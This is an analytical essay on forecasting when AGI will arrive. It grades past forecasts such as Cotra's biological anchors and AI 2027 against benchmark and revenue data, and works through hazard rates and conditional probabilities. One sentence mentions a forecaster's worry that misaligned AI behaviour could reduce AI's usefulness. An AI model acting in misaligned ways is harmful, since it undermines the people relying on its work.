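Others reached similar dates by similar reasoning. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed that the exponential growth of computing would itself speed up, and expected human-level AI by 2029. Neither date has passed. Even if one proves right, the price of computing will explain only part of the result.

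### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published the most influential forecast of this kind. She estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI by comparing it with several biological quantities, such as the computing done by a human brain. She then calculated when developers would have that much effective compute. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. Most held up well, including her forecasts of spending and the price of computing. The large error was in algorithmic progress:

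| Growth per year | Assumed in 2020 | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a lower rate for AGI, because researchers can make progress more easily on a narrow, well-defined problem. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains. Cotra said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

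At a constant 10.7-fold growth rate, effective compute reaches a given level in 54% of the time it takes at 3.6-fold, so a wait from 2020 to 2053 would instead end in about 2038. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model also let AI speed up research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version in 2025 and got 2030.

The model's structure was sound, but its forecast was off by decades, mostly because of one number. It also understated the uncertainty about the date. Cotra had put the chance of AGI arriving as early as today's typical forecasts at under 10%. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used single values for growth rates when it needed ranges. A range wide enough to include threefold algorithmic progress would have made the model assign much more probability to early dates.

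### Benchmarks and revenue since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting geopolitical events. The table adds LEAP's medians from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

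| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, averages for all three groups well below | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by spring 2026 |
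| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| All frontier AI revenue, annualised, end of 2026 | Todd $225 billion | Still open, possibly too high |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. The same was true of an earlier tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The same groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

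Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
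| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Most had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They therefore expected much faster progress than most people. But within the group, those who expected such machines later forecast the next year's benchmark scores at least as well as those who expected them sooner.

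Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Applying their expected growth to the correct figure raises the forecast to about $22 billion, which is still well short of actual revenue.

### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math questions, each with a $1 million prize.

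Less than two years later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Forecasts from 2025 were closer but still far too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

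Extrapolating a trend would not have given a clear answer here. AI had solved no Millennium problems before September 2026, and nobody knew what benchmark score would correspond to solving one. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Developers could also spend enormous sums on a single problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites reports of up to 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing for Navier–Stokes.

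AI's results on less famous problems are more mixed. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI, alone or with people, had solved 10 of the 49 open problems in Epoch's FrontierMath collection by autumn, including 1 of the 3 classed as breakthroughs but only 2 of the 18 classed as solid results. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI can solve a very hard problem without being able to solve most of the easier ones. The Navier–Stokes result therefore doesn't justify moving an AGI forecast 28 years earlier.

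### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives numbers for particular months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario, which they had co-written, with what actually happened. They calculated a pace for each prediction, where 100% means progress was on schedule and 50% means that six months of predicted progress took a year. The overall pace was about 65%.

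Individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company did. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

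The 65% also depends on how the scores are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, so that a topic with many predictions wouldn't dominate. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. With more data, they raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90% in August.

The difference has a large effect on the scenario's later dates. *AI 2027* has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If everything since its publication in April 2025 ran at a constant fraction of the predicted pace, that period would shift as follows:

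| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they did not adopt the dates in the first row as their forecast. Allowing for the slowdown moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They graded their own work, but published a spreadsheet of every prediction so that others could check it.

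Progress ran at 70–90% of the pace that *AI 2027* predicted, but the scenario was still closer to events than most forecasts of the time. Many readers considered it extreme, yet its revenue forecast was too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Which trend continued

Todd blames many of his misses on uncertainty about which trend to extend. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the long-run rate. He often forecast something in between, but the faster rate continued.

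LEAP's forecasts of the 80% time horizon seem to be based on its long-run growth rate, a doubling every seven months. In April 2026 the panel started from a horizon of 1.5 hours. At the long-run rate, it would reach 3.4 hours at the end of the year, exactly the experts' median. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still running.

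In its longer forecast, the panel expected slower progress than either trend implies. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. A seven-month doubling time from the same starting point gives September 2027.

The 50% horizon allows a comparison over a longer period. The table extends GPT-5's 137 minutes from August 2025 by 15 months:

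| Reading of "the trend continues" | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-run rate (doubling every 7 months) | 10 hours |
| Faster rate since 2024 (every 4 months) | 31 hours |
| Further acceleration (4 months at first, then 10% less each time) | 51 hours |
| METR's result | about 40 hours |

The long-run rate did much worse than the other two. The result lies about halfway between the forecasts from the faster rate and from further acceleration, and because METR changed its tasks during the period, we can't tell which of those two was better. The comparison also uses some hindsight. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at 135 days, which would have given a forecast of 24 hours.

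The faster rate is therefore the best-supported choice for measures covering the whole field. For Anthropic alone, forecasts that assumed acceleration did better, if METR is right that the company's pace has roughly doubled. But including acceleration didn't guarantee a good forecast. The AI Futures Project's model includes it, and its forecast still underestimated how much progress would speed up in 2026.

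A forecaster also has to extend the trend on a suitable scale. Todd admits that he had treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%. The equivalent rise is closer to 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later. If the odds of solving a problem had kept multiplying at that rate, the score would have been about 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But the forecast still depends on the period used to measure the trend. A forecaster who started from the 24% that OpenAI's o3 scored in December 2024 would have predicted only about 55%.

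Forecasters have also switched between trends as new data arrived. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had forecast, and in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029. By April the AI Futures Project had seen stronger models and a revised METR suite. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and moved his median to mid-2028. In August he moved it to November 2027. Cotra also found by March that the software forecasts she had made in January were much too conservative.

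### Forecasts that were too early

Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly been too optimistic. Todd found that they were off only slightly, and suggests that what they expect in six months tends to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists several dates that they missed. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

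The Ledger's score of one hit in five is weak evidence, because it is a small tracker that uses AI models to check its verdicts and had settled only five forecasts by September 2026. Some of the misses were also closer than others. Coding agents spread quickly soon after Altman's date, and AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, so those forecasts look early by a year or so. Musk's is much further from coming true, because AI is still worse than people at many ordinary jobs. Anthropic's own forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is not yet due, but Redwood Research gave it only about a 6% chance of coming true.

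Some forecasts failed because capable systems didn't have the expected effects. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Forecasters in Epoch's survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

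### Why the record says little about AGI dates

Most of the recent misses come from less than two years of progress, and they aren't independent. The same models that improved at mathematics also improved at programming and at long software tasks, and reinforcement learning contributed to all three. A forecaster who underestimated its effect would have been too low on every benchmark in Todd's table, so the table should count as closer to one or two surprises than to five.

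The scoring date also affects the results. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already be proven too low, but not yet too high. Todd's $90 billion example therefore counts as a miss, while his own forecast of $225 billion remains open. Scoring everything in January 2027 would be fairer to the cautious forecasters.

AGI forecasts have the opposite bias. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts of early dates, such as Musk's, can be proved wrong. Forecasters have already revised many of the later dates. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 if science continued undisrupted, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Such revisions show that progress surprised people, but the new dates could still be wrong.

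Benchmarks also predict economic effects poorly. Todd had expected most of the economy to change little, and so far AI has had no large effect on total output or employment. AI revenue beat the forecasts, so customers clearly find AI useful, but revenue would still have to grow about a hundredfold to reach the level Todd associates with AGI.

Skill at short-range forecasting also does not show whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Extending the current trend was more accurate than the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance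 and domain experts 9%.

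## From a conditional forecast to an overall probability

To turn a conditional forecast into an overall probability, a forecaster has to estimate two more things: how likely the condition is, and how likely AGI is if the condition fails. The law of total probability then combines them:

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × (1 − P(C))

Suppose a forecaster thinks the recent pace of AI progress has a 60% chance of holding until the end of 2030, and that AGI by then has a 60% chance if the pace holds and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The case where the pace holds contributes 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percentage points, and the other case contributes 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 points, so the overall probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is 40%.

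These figures are invented, and people could reasonably choose others. The table changes one at a time:

| Estimate | Range | Overall probability of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pace holds | 40% to 80% | 30% to 50% |
| Chance of AGI if it holds | 30% to 90% | 22% to 58% |
| Chance of AGI if it doesn't | 2% to 30% | 37% to 48% |

The chance of AGI if the pace holds matters most here, mainly because it has the widest range. People who agree about the trend can still disagree about how far it must continue before AI counts as AGI. For a forecaster who has settled that question, the chance that the pace holds matters more. If AGI is 95% likely when the pace holds, raising the chance that it holds by ten percentage points raises the overall probability by 8.5 points, compared with five in the original example.

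Leaving out the futures where the pace doesn't hold would lower this forecaster's overall probability by only four percentage points. The omission matters more for someone who doubts the trend. If they give the pace only a 20% chance of holding, their overall probability is also 20%, and 8 of those 20 points come from futures where it doesn't hold.

### Slower, steady and faster progress

The pace can also fail to hold because progress speeds up. Giving AGI only a 10% chance in that case makes sense only if nearly every departure from the trend is a slowdown. Suppose the forecaster keeps the 60% for a steady pace but splits the other 40%:

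| Scenario | Probability | AGI by 2030 in that scenario | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 36 points |
| Faster | 15% | 80% | 12 points |

The overall probability has risen from 40% to about 50%. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes it hard to dismiss the faster scenario, but Google DeepMind's steady capability index is a reason not to give it too much weight.

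Some forecasters instead split the condition into parts. For example, they might give money, chips, electricity and new algorithms a 70% chance each of keeping up, then multiply to get 24%. This is correct only if the four are independent. If all four depended entirely on high AI revenue, they would keep up or fall behind together, and the chance that all of them keep up would be 70%. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of each part on the assumption that the earlier ones have held.

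### How AI's success affects the trend

AI revenue matters so much because capable AI earns the money that pays for more computing power. In July, Wiblin reported that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, which left more of its revenue for research and training. Demand for chips was also growing faster than supply. The price of renting an H100 had risen 50% since December, even though much better chips were available.

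Wiblin adds that healthy revenue growth keeps investors putting money into the sector. If computing power is still growing fast in 2030, AI will therefore probably have earned a great deal by then, which would itself suggest that AGI is close. An invented example with two equally likely worlds shows why this matters:

| | AI proves very useful | AI remains a limited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in compute continues | 90% | 30% |
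| AGI by 2030 if it continues | 76% | 12% |
| AGI by 2030 if it slows | 45% | 5% |

These numbers reproduce the original estimates. Growth continues in 60% of cases, and AGI has a 60% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. But suppose a government guaranteed fast growth regardless of how much AI earned. Continued growth would then no longer be evidence that AI was useful, so the two worlds would stay equally likely and the chance of AGI would be 44% instead of 60%. If the government forced growth to slow, the chance would be 25% instead of 10%. Compute itself therefore changes the chance of AGI by 19 points, so anyone who predicted a policy's effect from the 50-point gap between the conditional forecasts would greatly overestimate it.

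More capable AI could also end the trend by giving people more reason to slow progress down. When Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, they also called for an industry-wide pause. In 2023, Wiblin decided against signing a public letter calling for a pause, but by July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the downsides.

A pause is therefore most likely in the futures where AGI would otherwise come soonest. A forecaster who allows for a pause by reducing every date's probability by the same percentage will probably reduce the probabilities of early dates too little. Few people publish the estimates needed to make this adjustment more accurately. One reader of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts asked for a companion group that would regularly forecast AI policy.

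### Random variation in the trend

Even if nothing interrupts AI development, progress will be faster in some years than in others. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how much such variation affects forecasts, using cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer.

Their basic model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes every year by a constant average amount plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so after a bad year costs don't tend to return to the old trend line. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and a forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is:

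K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true average. The second term, τ²/m, comes from having to estimate that average from a limited record. A mistake in the yearly rate adds to the forecast error every year, so the resulting error grows in proportion to τ and its square grows in proportion to τ². A longer record makes the mistake smaller. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record.

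The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the formula, as a multiple of K:

| Years ahead | 5-year record | 16-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. The errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A good or bad year tended to carry over into the next, and the model fitted well once they allowed for this. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to 16 years, the longest they tested in detail.

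The formula shows how much random variation lowers the probability of reaching a milestone if the trend continues. In the earlier extrapolation, models doubled their 80% time horizon every four months and reached year-long tasks in October 2029. That takes 9.4 doublings from September 2026, and the trend would bring almost 13 by the end of 2030, so without random variation the chance of reaching year-long tasks by then would be 100%. If a typical yearly shock is one doubling and the record covers five years, the typical error by the end of 2030 is 2.8 doublings, and the chance falls to a little under 90%. If the squared error is twice as large, the chance is about 80%.

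The true uncertainty for AI is probably larger. In the cost data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the sample, and AI time horizons have been growing faster still. The faster trend in AI also began only in 2024, and the full formula, which also accounts for uncertainty in K, doesn't work with three or fewer yearly changes. Monthly measurements would improve the estimate of K, but not of the average rate, which depends only on the first and last points of the record.

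Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they had not clearly improved over the whole record. One was nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would last, so the tests probably make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Even among the remaining technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted when forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead.

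Their result on longer records is no reason to prefer AI's long-run rate if reinforcement learning changed the pace in 2024, because older data help only if the average rate stays the same.

### The chance of AGI in each year

Forecasts for dates after 2030 depend heavily on the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. If the hazard rates for the next n years are h₁ to hₙ, the probability of AGI within n years is:

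1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Writing for 80,000 Hours, Todd argues that the hazard rate for AGI (the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) is not roughly constant, as people often assume, but highest while the compute and labour going into AI are growing fastest. Companies can currently run about three times as many AI models each year as the year before. They can also train each one with more compute and better algorithms, so the models become more capable as well as more numerous. He expects the hazard rate to fall substantially once limits on chips and researchers slow this growth, between about 2028 and 2032.

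Suppose the hazard rate is 15% a year from 2027 through 2030. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. What happens afterwards makes a large difference by 2040:

| Hazard rate after 2030 | AGI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| 15% (no fall) | 90% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 4% | 65% |

If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the chance of it arriving in the following ten years is 80% if the annual probability stays at 15%, but only 34% if it stays at 4%.

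Todd estimates that two years' progress would take three to five years if only compute growth slows, and five to seven if hiring slows too. If each unit of progress brings the same chance of AGI, a hazard rate of 15% would fall to between 6% and 10% in the first case, and to between 4% and 6% in the second. The 4% in the table is therefore at the low end of what his argument supports.

#### Todd's three scenarios

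Todd's 40/30/30 split, which assumes no major pause, implies a gentler fall at first. His fast scenario (40%), with transformative AI in the next few years, roughly follows from extending revenue trends, assuming that data shortages and slow adoption won't matter much, and expecting AI to speed up its own development at least a little. In the medium scenario (30%), progress slows, but AI is close enough by then that an Automated Coder is still likely in the early 2030s. AI better than human experts might follow a year later or take three to ten years. The remaining 30% includes a long scenario, in which the economy can't supply enough compute for AI to master ill-defined work.

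If the fast scenario runs through the end of 2029, a 40% chance over the three and a quarter years from October 2026 is a hazard rate of about 15% a year. The medium scenario takes up half of the remaining probability over the next six years, or about 11% a year. Todd's split is therefore consistent with most of the fall in the hazard rate coming after 2035, but his figures are too rough to determine how steep the fall is.

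The first two scenarios add up to a 70% chance before 2036, assuming no major pause. Elsewhere, Todd puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% without that condition. If the two milestones are about equally hard, these figures are consistent as long as the chance of a major pause is below 29%, even if a pause would rule out AGI until 2036.

#### Weak points in the argument

Todd's argument is strongest if AGI mainly requires a certain amount of effective compute, because developers pass possible thresholds fastest when their inputs are growing fastest. But AGI might instead require a new idea, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job. The chance of finding that idea in a given year depends on how much research people do that year, and the amount of research keeps rising even when its growth slows. Suppose total compute triples in both 2027 and 2028, then grows by 50% a year. Researchers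 would have about 1.6 times as much compute in 2031 and 2032 as in the previous five years combined. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2030, the chance of reaching it each year could then be higher than before, unless the idea is very hard to find.

The hazard rate could also stay high if AI is already close to AGI when the slowdown begins, as Todd's medium scenario allows. The date of the slowdown is uncertain too. If the hazard rate stayed at 15% through 2032 before falling to 4%, the chance of AGI by 2040 would be 73% instead of 65%.

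Another reason to expect the rate to fall doesn't depend on chips at all. Forecasters don't know whether current methods can lead to AGI, and every year without AGI makes it less likely that they can. Suppose there is an even chance that current methods are enough, in which case the hazard rate is 28%, or that AGI needs a breakthrough, in which case it is 2%. Both rates stay constant, but the overall rate falls:

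| Years without AGI | Chance that current methods are enough | Overall hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | 4% | 3% |

This makes a falling hazard rate more plausible even to someone who expects chip production to keep growing. It also means that if 2030 passes without AGI, forecasters should give more weight to the possibility that something important is missing, rather than simply moving every date back by four years.

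### Three forecasters with one model

The August forecasts for the Automated Coder by Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, who share a model, show how much difference the hazard rate makes. From the dates that Lifland and colleagues published, we can calculate the average hazard rate on either side of each forecaster's median:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Yearly hazard rate before the median | Yearly hazard rate after it |
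|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 51% | 49% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 25% | 7% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 20% | 4% |

Kokotajlo's rate hardly changes, because he expects the Automated Coder to arrive before growth in compute and labour slows much. Lifland's rate falls to about a fifth of its earlier level, similar to the drop in the illustration with 15% and 4%. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead also gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His hazard rate is therefore about 20% in 2029, 13% a year in the following five years, and under 5% after that.

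The late dates differ far more than the medians. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that uncertainty spreads over more years in the late part of a forecast because compute and human labour grow more slowly in later years. If progress slowed to two-sevenths of its present speed, as in the worst case of Todd's range, four years' worth of progress at the present speed would take 14 years. Forecasters who disagree moderately about how much progress the Automated Coder requires can then disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

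A reader who trusts all three forecasters equally can average their probabilities. If each forecaster's hazard rate stays constant between the published dates, the average reaches 50% by autumn 2028 and about 66% by January 2030, but doesn't reach 90% until the early 2050s. One forecaster's median wouldn't show that an early date is likely while a very late one remains a real possibility.

### How much to allow for mistakes in the model

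The three forecasters also disagree about how far to trust their model. The model's estimate for Halstead was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Among other things, he worried that the model used rough data and that poor judgment or misaligned behaviour might make AI less useful for coding.

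The law of total probability can show what such a correction implies. Halstead's lower figures follow from an 80% chance that the model is basically right and, if it is wrong, a 20% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives by 2035. He didn't calculate them this way, but spelling out these assumptions lets others check whether they agree. Someone who gave the model a 50% chance of being right and kept the other assumptions would get 45% by 2030 and 65% by 2035.

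Forecasters often assume that unknown mistakes make a model's dates too early. Lifland chose a later date than the model for this reason both in 2025 and in August 2026. The second adjustment may have been in the wrong direction, because three months later Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. The AI Futures Project reports that their medians for the Automated Coder had already become about a year and a half earlier in the first quarter of 2026. When a median can move that far in three months, the range around it should be at least a few years wide.

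Model error should therefore widen a forecast in both directions, though mostly toward later dates. A milestone expected in two years can arrive at most two years early, but it could arrive decades late.

Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the methods can share the same errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts based on Moore's law, which assumes that costs fall steadily over time, with forecasts based on Wright's law, which links costs to total past production. In the vast majority of cases, the two were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. The AI Futures Project's three methods for dating the Automated Coder also extend recent trends in the same technology. If reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, all three would probably give dates that were too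 early, so their agreement justifies only a slightly narrower range of dates.

### How much weight to give to disagreement

Readers of the August forecasts disagreed about what the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts meant. One told the AI Futures Project that if the two couldn't persuade each other, studying their work wouldn't change the reader's mind much. Another thought it informative that forecasters with similar information predicted such different speeds. The gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland has stayed about the same size as the forecast dates have come closer, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledged was "somewhat concerning".

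The second reader has the better argument. People who have shared their evidence and still disagree are probably making different judgments about things nobody has measured. Wiblin lists four that separate those who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years:

- how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people
- whether current models lack some crucial ability that current methods can't easily teach
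- how much training on checkable tasks improves other work
- whether a shortage of compute would cancel out most of the benefit of automating research

Wiblin quotes Christiano, who wrote in March that we no longer have strong quantitative signs that transformative AI isn't coming soon and "are flying blind". Christiano considered timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends, which is weaker than saying the trends make them likely. While the evidence is this poor, a forecaster should give some weight to both camps, even if one seems more convincing.

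80,000 Hours compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode, which nobody should consider safe just because the other 70% disagree. The analogy is a good argument for preparing for early AGI, but it doesn't show how likely early AGI is, because passengers would refuse to board even at a much lower risk.

A forecaster can get an overall probability by weighting each camp's forecast by the chance that the camp is right. Suppose the early camp puts AGI before 2030 at 80% and the late camp puts it at 5%. A 30% chance that the early camp is right gives an overall probability of about 28%, and a 50% chance gives about 43%. 80,000 Hours observes that the people who know most about the technology seem to expect AGI soonest. That is a reason to give the early camp more weight, though people who believe AGI is near are also more likely to choose a career in AI.

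Todd says that putting the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% is clearly overconfident. With these figures, a forecaster would have to give the early camp less than a 7% chance of being right to get below 10%. That is hard to justify when forecasters who expected fast progress have recently been closer to the truth than most others.

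## How to state a conditional forecast

Public statements about AGI rarely contain enough information to calculate an overall probability or to check the forecast later. 80,000 Hours quotes Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, as saying AGI was "probably 3–5 years away" in January 2025 and "only a few years out" in June 2026. The first statement implies AGI in 2028–2030. If "a few" means two to four, the second implies mid-2028 to mid-2030, so readers can't tell from the wording whether he had changed his mind.

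### What the wording has to settle

For other people to be able to check a conditional forecast, it needs seven parts:

- the quantity that has to keep growing, and who measures it
- its growth rate, with the period over which the forecaster measured it
- how long the growth has to last
- the milestone, and who decides whether AI has reached it
- several dates with probabilities, instead of a single date
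- the probability that the condition holds
- what would void the forecast

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) supplies most of these in a forecast about office work. Experienced workers judged AI's answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends persist, the paper forecasts 88–97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality". Readers can repeat the calculation from the starting figures. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, the success rate reaches a little over 90% at the start of 2030. Readers still have to judge how likely the trends are to persist.

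Amodei's sentence about what "cannot possibly" take more than a few years "if the exponential continues" needs more work. The version below takes its growth figures from 80,000 Hours, but its percentages are invented, since only Amodei could supply his own:

> In September 2026 the best AI models could complete three-hour tasks on METR's suite with 80% reliability, and this task length had doubled about every four months since 2024. Suppose it keeps doubling at least once every five months, on average, until AGI arrives or January 1, 2030, whichever comes first. The chance of AGI is then 10% by the start of 2028, 50% by the start of 2029 and 95% by the start of 2030. This condition has a 60% chance of holding. If it fails, AGI has a 15% chance of arriving by the start of 2030. The forecast is void if no independent group measures task lengths over this period.

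The 95% represents "cannot possibly", and "a few years" is taken to mean four. The overall probability of AGI by the start of 2030 is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 63%, which is a much weaker claim than the original sentence suggests.

The condition allows five months per doubling because progress is uneven, and one late model could void a forecast that required exactly four. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, task length would reach about 3,070 hours by January 2030, or a year and a half of work. At one doubling every five months, it would reach 768 hours, or four and a half months of work.

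The condition also has to end when AGI arrives. Otherwise, if AGI arrived in 2028 and governments halted training in 2029, the forecast would be void even though it had been right.

A forecast of AGI needs a definition and a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute's panel of forecasters is the judge, because the question asks when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

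The last sentence of the rewritten forecast could easily apply, because METR can't make new tasks fast enough to keep up with the best models, according to 80,000 Hours. A careful forecaster would name a second measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, to use if the first one fails.

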